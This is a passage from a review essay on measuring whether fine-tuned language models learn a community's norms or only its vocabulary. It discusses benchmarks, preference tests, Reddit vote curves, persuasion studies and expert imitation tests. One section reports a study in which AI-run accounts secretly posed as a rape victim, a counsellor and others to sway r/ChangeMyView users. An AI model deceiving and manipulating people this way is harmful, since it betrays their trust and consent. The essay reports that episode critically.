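To check the method, the researchers took 281 similar items by hand from a deep learning textbook. Across six models, scores on the automatic and handmade items correlated at 0.99. Six models is a small sample, but another experiment also supports the method. Copies of Llama-2 trained on fields close to artificial intelligence ranked AI terms better than copies trained on more distant fields, such as materials science. Perplexity followed the expected pattern less closely.

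This is good evidence that the benchmark measures domain knowledge, which is all its designers claim. It shows very little about whether a model has learned norms. A model that completes "An increase agreed in advance on a loan is" with *riba* has learned what the term covers. But an author defending the brothers might write "It is a mistake to call this small increase *riba*," and the benchmark would give a model the same credit for predicting the last word.

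Running the program on a collection of fatwas to look for verdicts among the missing words would not help much either. The program discards common function words and any word that appears in the sentences for more than 80% of the keywords. In a collection of rulings, it would probably discard "not" and "permissible".

The benchmark is still useful alongside a test of stance. If a model gets better at predicting the field's terms while its rulings stay the same, it has probably learned the subject without adopting the norms. The choice of baseline matters, though, because Sharma and colleagues found that chat versions of models generally ranked the terms worse than versions without chat training. Comparing a model without chat training to a fine-tuned chat model would mix the effects of chat training with those of the community's texts.

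### Norms that members described

The measures so far start from what a program can easily count, whereas Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025), in *Research Borderlands*, started by asking community members what their norms were. They surveyed 78 researchers and then interviewed ten who write for more than one field. The interviewees brought different versions of their own papers' introductions, such as one rejected by a language-technology conference and its rewrite for another venue, and explained each change.

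The norms included length, tables, figures, jargon, formality, numerical evidence, the order of the argument and which classic works to cite. Nine of the ten interviewees said they reframed a paper's contribution for each community. One recalled upsetting reviewers by writing "minorities", a word that marked the author as an outsider. So a community can have norms about vocabulary, and a model that has learned which words to avoid has learned something about the group, even if its reasoning hasn't changed.

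The researchers turned a number of these norms into measures. For jargon they scored how strongly each word $w$ is associated with a community $c$,

$$\text{NPMI}(w,c)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}}{-\log p(w,c)},$$

which is positive if the word occurs in that community's papers more often than chance would predict, and averaged the scores over an introduction. They applied their measures to 81,178 papers from 11 communities within computer science. Jargon differed most between the communities, while formality hardly differed at all.

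They then had five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite introductions from one community for another, with only an instruction and no fine-tuning. The vocabulary of the rewrites nearly always moved towards the target community's, but each of the other measures moved in the same direction whatever the target was. For example, the introductions always became shorter, even when the target was machine learning, whose researchers write longer introductions than the other communities on average (695 words against 602). For that target, a GPT model cut the text by roughly 280 to 360 words.

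These models are old now, and newer ones may adapt better, but the design is still worth copying. If Bhatt and colleagues had studied only one community, and it happened to write short introductions, they could have wrongly reported that the models had learned its norm for length. A fine-tuning study can guard against this error by training one copy of a model on each of two communities with opposite norms and checking that the copies' outputs diverge.

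The researchers left out some norms raised in the interviews, including citations, verbosity and figurative language, because they had no reliable way to score them. They scored framing, the norm interviewees mentioned most often, by using word lists to detect ten research values, such as novelty or efficiency, and comparing the resulting profiles. By this measure, the other communities' introductions already had a similarity of 0.88 to machine learning's and 0.97 to language technology's. This left little room for a model to improve, which made framing one of the hardest norms to test.

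### Holding the vocabulary fixed

If learning the vocabulary improves nearly every score, one remedy is to write two answers that use the same vocabulary and take opposite stances, and see which the model finds more probable. For a question $q$ and an answer $c$ of $T$ words, the score is

$$s(c\mid q)=\frac{1}{T}\log p(c\mid q),$$

which is the fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed. Dividing by $T$ matters because each further word lowers the total probability, so a longer answer would otherwise tend to lose. (In practice, $T$ counts the pieces of words that the model works with.) The model's preference is the score of the answer the community endorses minus the score of the one it rejects.

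For the brothers' loan, the endorsed answer could be "The extra is riba, so he may not keep it," and the rejected one "The extra is not riba, so he may keep it." Both use the same ten words. Here are invented scores for three models:

| Model | Endorsed answer | Rejected answer | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Fine-tuned, learned only the vocabulary | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
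| Fine-tuned, learned the ruling | −1.5 | −1.9 | +0.4 |

Both fine-tuned models predict the jurists' answer much better than the baseline does, with the perplexity of that answer falling from about 10 to 4.5. A researcher who measured only perplexity would rate the two models as equally good. Measuring each model's preference between rulings shows that one still favours the wrong ruling.

In *Assert, don't describe*, a preprint from the small research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wanted to know which styles of writing about animals would make a model more favourable to animal welfare. They first fine-tuned models on different kinds of passage and measured perplexity on questions about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging both seemed to have a strong effect. But the moral passages contained words such as "cruelty" where their counterparts had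 "protocol" or "contamination risk". When the researchers rewrote the passages so that both versions had nearly the same animal-welfare words, the differences in perplexity almost disappeared. They concluded that the models had been learning vocabulary rather than stance.

*Assert, don't describe* replaced perplexity with 50 pairs of answers adapted from ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about animal ethics published in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). The paper's forum summary gives one pair in full. Both answers accept that octopuses are sentient and that confinement and slaughter harm them, but one ends "so farming them is unethical and inhumane" and the other ends "but consumer demand makes farming them ethically defensible enough".

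For training, they wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages, 100 for each of ten features of style. One passage in each pair had the feature and the other lacked it, which gave 20 sets of 100 passages. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, separately on each set with five random seeds, producing 200 fine-tuned models.

In the smaller model, seven features, including moral vocabulary, emotion words and confident assertion, strengthened the preference for the pro-animal answer compared with passages that lacked them. Hedging and concrete sensory detail weakened it, and first-person writing made no clear difference. The larger model's effects were mostly in the same direction, but only six of the ten were statistically significant. Brazilek and Dunn infer that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from descriptive text.

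The models' preferences before fine-tuning complicate the interpretation of these results. Both models already preferred the pro-animal answer in 48 of the 50 pairs, with an average preference of +0.77 for Llama and +0.59 for Mistral. Training on confidently worded passages lowered Llama's preference to +0.69, and training on passages without the confident wording lowered it further, to +0.50. The confident wording therefore reduced the decline but did not prevent it. For Llama, only moral vocabulary, evaluative language and descriptions of severe harm raised the preference above its starting point. The researchers attribute the decline to training on 100 short passages about one subject, which they say narrows a model's range whatever the passages' content.

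The vocabulary matching also covers only words about animal welfare. The average overlap of 0.94 is the number of these words that two answers share, divided by the number of different ones in both together. Counting every word in the octopus pair gives an overlap of 13 out of 26, or 0.5. "Unethical" and "inhumane" occur only in the pro-animal answer, so training on passages full of moral condemnation might favour that answer just by making such words more probable. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tend to be plain assertions while the others make more concessions, which could also help explain the result for hedging. They think the effects are large enough to reflect stance, and they may well be right, but the test is least convincing for moral vocabulary and hedging.

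Contrast cases offer a way round the problem by putting the same two answers about the brothers' loan after two different questions. In case A the brothers agreed the extra beforehand, and in case B the borrower gave it unasked. The measure is the model's preference for prohibition in A minus its preference for prohibition in B. If a model scores one sentence higher merely because of its words or grammar, it will do so about equally in both cases, and the effect will mostly cancel out. A model that prefers prohibition by 0.4 in both cases has a difference of zero, and has learned only to associate *riba* with "may not". A model that prefers prohibition by 0.4 in A and permission by 0.3 in B has a difference of 0.7, and its ruling depends on the fact that matters to jurists.

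The test still needs community members to confirm that both answers sound natural and that the changed fact changes the ruling. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold for commercial models. It only compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answers that somebody else wrote. A model could assign the right answer a higher probability every time and still write something else when a user asks about the loan in an ordinary conversation.

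## What the community's own reactions can show

Comparing a model's preference between two answers works only if someone has first identified which answer the community would endorse. On an online forum, people's reactions can help identify it. Members vote comments up or down and reply to some but not others, and moderators remove comments that break the rules. A researcher can collect millions of these reactions without asking anyone, and they can reveal norms that nobody has written down. But it is hard to know what members were reacting to, since an upvote may reward a sound argument, a good joke or just an early comment.

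### Approval as a curve

The social psychologist Jay Jackson proposed in the 1960s that a norm is best drawn as a curve. In his return potential model, the horizontal axis shows the degree of some behaviour, such as how formal a remark is, and the vertical axis shows the approval or disapproval a person can expect for it. The highest point marks the ideal behaviour, but the curve may have a long flat top, where the group approves equally of a wide range of behaviour.

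Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ValueScope*, drew such curves for 13 Reddit communities concerned with gender, politics, science and finance. They chose six behaviours: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. The height of the curve at a given degree of a behaviour, band $i$, is

$$\hat\psi_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\psi(a_j),$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_{N_i}$ are the comments that fall in that band and $\psi(a)$ is the community's expected approval of comment $a$, measured as upvotes minus downvotes.

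Serious and joking comments also differ in content, so a plain average would mislead. The researchers therefore had a small Llama 3 model rewrite each comment at five levels of one behaviour while keeping the content. One program scored the change in behaviour, and another, trained on that community's votes, predicted the change in approval. In their illustration, "ty!" has a formality of 0.2 and a predicted score of 2, while "thank you" has 0.4 and 5, so the extra formality raises the predicted score by three votes. They sampled 50,000 comments per community for rewriting and averaged the changes to produce the curve.

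The science forum r/askscience forbids memes and jokes, and approval there peaks towards the serious end of the humour scale. Its members disapprove of toxic comments and strongly approve of very supportive ones. Members of its parody, r/shittyaskscience, also prefer support to toxicity, but less strongly. In the politics forums, neutral comments satisfy the norm for formality about as well as very formal ones, but approval falls steeply as comments become casual.

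When testing a fine-tuned model, a similarity score favours the answers closest to the community's typical text, whereas a return potential curve would accept any answer on its flat part, where the community approves about equally. The curve could also show when a model exaggerates a mild habit of the group.

Park and colleagues used human annotators to check the parts of their method. For each behaviour, three annotators compared about 450 pairs of comments, and their average agreement (kappa) was 0.56. The scoring programs matched their labels reasonably well, with average F1 scores (an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 74 to 83 out of 100. Annotators who knew the communities also examined 195 samples of original and rewritten comments. They judged the content at least roughly similar in 86% of cases, and considered 91% of the originals and 71% of the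 rewrites suitable for posting in the forum. Some of that drop is intended, because some rewrites were deliberately toxic.

The vote predictor is the weaker part. Given two comments, it picked the one with more votes 73.9% of the time, and the curves depend on its predictions for rewritten comments that nobody posted. Averaging over thousands of comments removes random errors, but it wouldn't remove a general bias toward Llama's prose. The researchers compared the finished curves with the forums' written rules and with earlier studies, which is a sensible check but works only for norms that somebody has already noticed. They didn't ask members whether the curves looked right.

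An average can also hide disagreement. Jackson called the degree of consensus about a norm its crystallisation. Park and colleagues found that norms tended to change more afterwards when members felt strongly about them but disagreed, though strength of feeling and degree of consensus together explained only 9–28% of the variation. If a community is divided over sarcasm, a model that matches the average may suit neither side.

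The more serious limit here is that all six behaviours concern manner. Two jurists can write equally polite, serious and long replies even if one permits the brothers' surplus and the other forbids it. The method is unsuited to drawing a curve for strictness about loans, because the rewriting step has to change a reply's manner while leaving its content alone, and a stricter ruling changes the content.

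### Turning acceptance into training data

In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) use reactions to train a model as well as to describe a community. They start from replies that a community has accepted, and they infer acceptance from signs such as upvotes, reposts and continued discussion. An encoder converts each reply, and the post it answered, into an embedding.

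When a new post arrives, the program finds the 150 earlier posts most like it and looks up the replies to them. It then scores any candidate reply $x$ by how crowded its surroundings are:

$$\text{score}(x)=\log\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the embeddings of the accepted replies, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly an accepted reply's contribution falls with its distance from the candidate. A candidate close to many accepted replies scores high. The program ranks candidate replies by this score and forms pairs, treating the higher-scoring reply in each as better. These pairs replace expert-marked pairs in direct preference optimisation.

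The researchers tested whether the score follows members' preferences in seven subreddits, using votes to determine which of two replies members preferred. The score picked the preferred reply in 57–72% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 65–80% for a model trained on preference labels. It came within two points of the trained model on r/askhistorians (72% against 74%) but was far behind on r/askculinary (57% against 72%). It did better where the votes were more lopsided.

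So the signal is real, but it mostly reflects what is typical. The reference pool in this test included all the earlier replies, even those that members had liked less, and the score measures closeness to that pool. Typical replies tend to be acceptable, which is presumably why the method works at all. It should work worst in communities whose best members often say something unusual.

The encoder is another reason for doubt. If it gives a ruling and its opposite similar embeddings, as it may with the invented sentences about *riba*, their density scores will barely differ. Gerard and Volkova obtained similar results with three encoders, but they did not test the effect of reversing the stance while keeping the vocabulary the same.

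The researchers then applied the method to communities where nobody had labelled any preferences. These were eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, specialised forums and Twitter, and groups on VKontakte, a Russian social network, that document a conflict. The collections ranged from about 43,000 to 9.2 million posts. For each one, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023, and had three AI judges compare its replies with those of other versions.

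The judges preferred the density-trained model to the unadapted model in 72–81% of comparisons, to a model with examples from the community in its prompt in 60–66%, and to a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same community's text in 54–58%. (For the Reddit community, the paper gives 53.8% in its table and 58.8% in its text.) The advantage is small in the last comparison, which is the one that matters here because ordinary fine-tuning had already supplied the vocabulary.

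Even that advantage may have nothing to do with norms. In one published example, a member of an eating-disorder community writes that they are about to binge. The conventionally fine-tuned model's reply repeatedly says sorry. The density-trained model's reply acknowledges that the moment is hard and suggests that the writer pause and breathe. The second reply is plainly better, but a judge could prefer it merely because it isn't repetitive.

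The method also fails when every candidate reply is far from anything the community has said, because it is designed to rank them anyway. In a discussion about whether compounded semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, was safe, the program ranked a definition of the keto diet above a question about a drug shortage. Neither reply addressed safety, but the model would still have learned from the pair.

### What the experts compared

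To test whether their AI judges could substitute for human judges, Gerard and Volkova recruited three domain experts for each of the four communities. The experts judged 200 examples kept out of training, 50 per community, by comparing a model's reply with a real member's reply to the same post.

The experts judged replies on relevance, or whether they suited the post and the community's norms, and on authenticity, or whether they matched the community's characteristic tone, framing and style of interaction. The researchers measured the experts' agreement with one another using Krippendorff's alpha, which is on the same scale as kappa.

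| Community | Agreement among experts (alpha) | Rank correlation, experts and AI judges | AI judges match expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 0.46 | 0.50 | 77.9% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 0.42 | 0.48 | 74.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 0.44 | 0.52 | 79.1% |
| Conflict groups, VKontakte | 0.51 | 0.55 | 82.0% |
| All | 0.46 | 0.51 | 78.4% |

The researchers conclude that the combined AI judges are at least as reliable as an additional human annotator. The figures are consistent with this but are only weak evidence for it. With 50 examples per community, each percentage could be off by about 12 points either way, so the differences between rows mean little.

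A match of 78% is also hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often the experts chose the real member's reply. Pythia-2.8B is a weak model, so the experts may have preferred the member's reply most of the time. If they did so in 78% of cases, a judge that always chose the member's reply would match them 78% of the time without knowing anything about the community. The headline results, however, compare one model with another. An AI judge might spot a clumsy model beside a real person and still be poor at choosing between two clumsy models.

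According to the abstract, domain experts preferred the density-trained replies to those from the other methods. However, the paper's expert results concern agreement and include no win rate for any version of the model. The paper also doesn't describe the experts. Clinicians helped prepare the eating-disorder data. If clinicians also judged the replies, they may have applied a different standard than a long-standing community member would.

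Whether "authenticity" measures norms or style depends on the community. Tone and style of interaction are matters of style, but in a support group they are also partly norms, because members owe a frightened person gentleness and a correct but cold reply would fail them. Framing is even less a matter of style alone, because treating a binge as an illness rather than a lack of willpower takes a position. So the criterion captures some norms, namely those about how members should address each other.

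The authenticity rating probably misses norms about what members should advise. A warm, fluent reply that encourages a stricter diet could score well on authenticity, and only the relevance criterion would give an expert a reason to reject it. To separate manner from advice, researchers could show experts a reply in the community's voice with advice its members would reject, beside a stiff reply with advice they would accept. If experts had to score manner and advice separately, their scores would show which of them the model had learned.

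### When the mood depends on the news

A community's average reaction is easier to imitate than its reaction to a particular event. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested this difference on Reddit posts from 2020 that linked to coronavirus news. Their benchmark, CARE, has 9,947 real comments from 207 subreddits on 2,166 articles. They used up to five of the most upvoted direct replies to each post to represent the community's reaction.

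Two Gemini models wrote one comment per post under three conditions. The prompt contained only the article, the article and the subreddit's name, or both of these plus the subreddit's description and an instruction to reason step by step about the subreddit's values. GPT-5 labelled the tone of every real and simulated comment, and the researchers accepted 96.6% of its labels in a manual check. They used the tones to classify attitudes as positive, negative or neutral.

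| Model and prompt | Attitude matches | Tone matches | Sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, article only | 63% | 41% | 37% |
| with subreddit name | 62% | 40% | 30% |
| with description and reasoning | 60% | 37% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, article only | 59% | 36% | 35% |
| with subreddit name | 63% | 42% | 28% |
| with description and reasoning | 62% | 38% | 23% |

Information about the community made the models better at telling which subreddits were gloomier than others and which used a wider range of tones, but these gains largely disappeared on individual posts. The clearest example is sarcasm, which appeared in about 22% of the real comments. The longest prompt brought both models almost exactly to that level, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's tones matched the community's less often than before, because it had learned how much sarcasm to use but not which news provoked it.

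Wen and colleagues describe a collapse at the level of single events, which slightly overstates the result for the attitude scores. The most upvoted real comment matched the community's overall attitude only 68% of the time, and a randomly chosen tone did so 40% of the time, so a model at 63% has little room to improve. The tone scores had much more room to improve but barely changed.

The averages also hide large differences between communities. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tones were more accurate with the longest prompt than with the article-only prompt for 71 subreddits, and less accurate for 103. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88 subreddits improved and 88 got worse. Telling a model which community it is writing for therefore doesn't reliably make it more faithful, and a study of one forum could have found that it helped or that it hurt.

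Wen and colleagues tested only prompted models, so fine-tuned models might do better. Chu and colleagues' fine-tuned models beat a prompted one, but only on whole collections of text, where prompting already looked successful. Fine-tuned models need the same test on individual events.

### Rewarded, then condemned

In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on a forum's rewarded comments wrote comments for that same forum. On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment shifts the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted comments there from accounts run with AI.

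Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment. For some, the models saw only the post. For others, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's history. The rest came from a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on comments with deltas to match the community's "writing style and implicit norms". For each comment, an AI judge chose the best of 16 drafts. The results cover 478 posts that nobody later deleted.

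| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Several models, post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Several models, with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on rewarded comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The fine-tuned model earned deltas about half as often as the others. Learning the community's style may have made its comments less persuasive, but the difference may also come from the underlying model, because the other comments came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Separating the two effects would require a baseline of GPT-4o alone, without fine-tuning, which is missing.

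One plausible reason the fine-tuning did not help more is that the model saw only winning comments, so it may mostly have learned the forum prose that winning and losing comments share.

These models were from 2024, and AI persuasion has since become its own research field. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot's covert arguments barely changed the views of people who had not asked for a debate.

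What happened next is more informative about norms than the rates are. The forum bans bots and requires people to disclose AI-written comments, so all of these comments broke its rules. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and collected 137 deltas. According to the draft, they also gained more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, and no user had suspected them of using AI.

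In April 2025 the moderators told the community that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). One moderator objected that the researchers had not asked beforehand and had manipulated members instead of observing them: "That is a line we cannot accept being crossed." The programmer Simon Willison quotes a reply in which the moderators also rejected the argument that the study's novelty justified it.

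The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and at first refused to block publication. *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university later told 404 Media the results would not be published. The figures above therefore come from a draft that had not been peer reviewed.

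A researcher who counted only deltas and karma would have classed these comments as among the most acceptable on the forum. Members were reacting to the text and could not take into account a fact it concealed. Some of a community's most important norms concern honesty, authorship and what a speaker has actually experienced, and votes on the text cannot show whether a model follows them.

### Who reacts, and to what

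Even without deception, popularity is a poor guide to correctness. On an advice forum, many voters can't check a legal or medical answer, so they judge it by how it reads. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* describes a preprint on 20 advice and support subreddits in which formal wording was associated with higher votes and accounts of personal experience with lower ones. The study is observational, so the wording may not have caused the votes, but a model trained on them could learn to write formally and still give bad advice. Timing also matters, and Park and colleagues' vote predictor became more accurate when given the post's title and the time of the comment.

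Removals should be better evidence, since a moderator who deletes a comment is enforcing a norm, but these studies use them least. Park and colleagues excluded deleted comments from their training data, and Gerard and Volkova's method learns from comments that remained online. Their program therefore has little basis for distinguishing a comment that moderators would remove at once from one that nobody happened to write. A better test would compare removed and surviving comments from the same thread, provided the researchers knew which rule each removal enforced.

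Members who only read leave no reactions, and those who quit the forum stop adding to its record. In 2021, users who disliked the tone of r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky share trading, founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. Park and colleagues found that members of the original forum then became less supportive and joked more. A model trained on its later votes would learn the norms of the people who stayed. Gerard and Volkova warn of the same bias, and add that users could coordinate their votes to teach a model false norms.

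A forum may also agree on something harmful. One community in Chu and colleagues' study promoted eating disorders, and a model trained on what that community accepts would learn to promote them too. It would still pass a test of whether it had learned the community's norms. Gerard and Volkova therefore advise treating their method as a tool for analysis unless a community has consented, has rules for its use and has a way to object.

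## Can experts tell the model from the member?

Forum members who vote on an answer don't know that a model may have written it. In an identification test, researchers instead tell the judges that one of several answers comes from a real member and ask them to find it. Collins's imitation game is a version in which all the players are people. When the test is used on a fine-tuned model, nobody needs to write down the community's norms beforehand, because the judges rely on their own sense of them. But the judges may identify the real member by something unrelated to norms.

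### Dennett and his model

The fullest test of this kind with experts concerned one man's views. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, the philosopher known for his writing on consciousness and free will. Dennett supplied the files and took part himself. The researchers cut 15 books and 269 articles into 1,828 passages, totaling about three million tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained the model on the full set four times. Only 254 of the passages came from interviews, so the model mainly learned to continue Dennett's prose. GPT-3 is long obsolete and its scores are mainly of historical interest, but later studies have rarely been designed as carefully.

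Dennett answered ten questions in 40 to 122 words each. The researchers then gave the model the same questions, presented as an interviewer's, and collected four replies to each without selecting for quality. So that length wouldn't reveal which answer was Dennett's, they discarded any reply more than five words shorter than his and cut the others at the first full stop after that point. One question took 22 attempts to produce four usable replies. They discarded only two replies for other reasons, one because it described Dennett in the third person and one because it might have caused offence. They also converted all quotation marks and dashes to a single form.

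The judges saw Dennett's answer alongside four machine answers and had to pick his. They then rated all five from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"). Dennett or one of the researchers had nominated the 25 experts, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of his work. The 302 blog readers came from Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, and more than half held advanced degrees in philosophy. The 98 ordinary participants had mostly never heard of Dennett, so they had to pick the answer by an "actual human philosopher" and rated all five on that basis.

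| Judges | Correct choices | Correct beyond guessing | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 51% | 39% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 48% | 35% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 24% | 5% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

A score of 51% would be a coin toss in a test with two answers, but here a guesser would be right only 20% of the time. The third column corrects for this. If a judge either recognises the right answer or guesses blindly among all $m$ answers, and is right in a share $p$ of cases, the share recognised is

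$$k=\frac{p-1/m}{1-1/m}.$$

For the experts this gives 39%, and on the same assumption they would have scored about 69% in a test with two answers. The researchers had expected them to score 80% in the actual test with five answers. Vice's headline, *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, overstates the result, since the experts found Dennett's answer two and a half times as often as they would have by guessing. The ordinary participants' score did not differ significantly from chance.

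### What gave Dennett away, and what didn't

The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used their surnames, except in one reply that used only pronouns. Some judges said afterwards that they had noticed this difference, and anyone who did could have picked the right answer without considering the philosophy. On the other eight questions, the experts were right 44% of the time.

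Some of the experts' other correct identifications depended more on content. On the question of whether animals can suffer, 64% of the experts were right. One machine reply called it very unlikely that chimpanzees can suffer, compared treating animals humanely with treating a stone well, and then contradicted itself about whether anyone can treat a dog badly. The experts rated it 1.20 out of 5 on average.

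On two questions, a machine answer got more votes than Dennett's. One asked whether we could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on them. Five of the 25 experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a machine answer saying that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, which looks like the opposite view.

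But Dennett famously argued that we may attribute beliefs to a system when doing so lets us predict what it will do. He later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, since he does "insist" that chess computers are very limited agents whose behaviour we can predict in this way. So the eleven experts had some reason to think that the machine answer was closer to his published position than the short answer he actually gave. They had been asked who wrote the text, so their choice was correctly marked wrong, though it might have been counted as right in a test of whether the model had learned Dennett's philosophy.

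Dennett said that we have free will, since we can ask for reasons and consider whether they persuade us. Eight experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a machine answer that called the question huge and complex, said there are different types of freedom, and, just before the length rule cut it off, gave the example of not being physically constrained. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that this is a standard move for compatibilists, who think we can be free even if physical forces determine everything we do, and that Dennett was a prominent compatibilist. But the largest group of experts still credited him with an answer that took no position on whether human beings have free will.

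The model had plainly learned Dennett's phrasing in training. The researchers checked for copying and found no long copied passages with distinctive philosophical content. But the model's answers contained 124 different five-word strings that also occur in his works, or about 38 per thousand words, compared with about 24 per thousand in Dennett's own answers. The researchers suggest the model may be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favourite phrases than he was.

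The paper reports that the model did not reliably represent Dennett's views, and that some answers were far from anything he would endorse even though they emulated his style. The experts' ratings support this. On average, they rated the machine answers between "a little" and "somewhat" like Dennett. However, the ratings are not independent of the guesses. A judge who had just picked an answer as Dennett's would probably not rate it as unlike him, and one who had spotted "Dave" might mark down the other four for that reason alone.

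### Competing with trained imitators

Later models imitate style much better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene to write.

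For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the summary back into the excerpt. The training data excluded the passage that everyone had to imitate.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In some comparisons, they chose the better-written passage. In others, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style and voice.

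The study reports these preferences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a passage that wins 74% of its comparisons has odds of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it is the odds that readers choose the AI passage divided by the odds that they choose the human one. If the AI passage wins a share $p$ of the comparisons,

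$$\text{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

A ratio of 1 means the judges had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human writers. The table also shows the AI's share of the choices in brackets. For the prompted models, this share is calculated from the formula.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
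| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Squaring makes the preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that the trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's passage nearly three times as often as the human one, not eight times. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the first two ratios for the prompted models as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but the writers chose the human passages between two and a half and three times as often as the models'.

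The reversal is still large. For 29 of the 30 authors, the fine-tuned model won more than half its comparisons on style. The researchers helped the model by generating a new passage when one left out part of the required content, and by having GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies before anyone judged the results. Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not edit their model's output in this way.

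The researchers compared the model's writing with that of other imitators rather than with the original authors' work, because judges might have remembered the original or found it online. A win therefore shows that readers found the model the better mimic of, say, Rushdie, but they might still have been able to tell its writing from his.

### The cues behind the experts' taste

When the trained writers compared human passages with those of the prompted models, they may have been reacting to something that affected their verdicts on both style and quality. The correlation between the two verdicts was 0.64 in these comparisons and 0.39 after fine-tuning. Among general readers it fell much less, from 0.52 to 0.45.

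The researchers attribute the stronger correlation to telltale faults in the prompted passages, such as clichés, purple prose and too much explanation, which counted against them on both questions. Once fine-tuning had removed these faults, an expert could find a passage faithful to the author without finding it well written, or the reverse. Part of the drop in correlation may be due to differences in the material (three models and 50 authors in one case, one model and 30 authors in the other).

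Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which fits the explanation. Among the prompted passages, the trained writers chose those with higher Pangram scores less often. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. Most of what put the writers off therefore remains unidentified, but it evidently overlapped with what Pangram detects.

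Much of these writers' preference disappeared along with the marks of chatbot prose, which suggests that a good part of it had been a reaction to those marks. Their judgments before fine-tuning are therefore weaker evidence that AI lacked some deep literary quality that only trained readers can perceive, though they may well perceive such qualities. Similarly, a jurist who rejects a chatbot's answer about the brothers' loan may be reacting to its bullet points and cheerful summary, and she may judge a fine-tuned model more favorably even if its ruling is no better.

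The judges also had to explain each choice in a few sentences. In one comparison, two of the three trained writers objected to the same overwrought metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. All three preferred a human imitation of the novelist Junot Díaz to a prompted model's poetic, cliché-ridden passage. They then preferred the fine-tuned model's passage, partly for its jokes and Spanish slang, such as "papi chulo". The slang is vocabulary, but using it wittily takes more than knowing the words.

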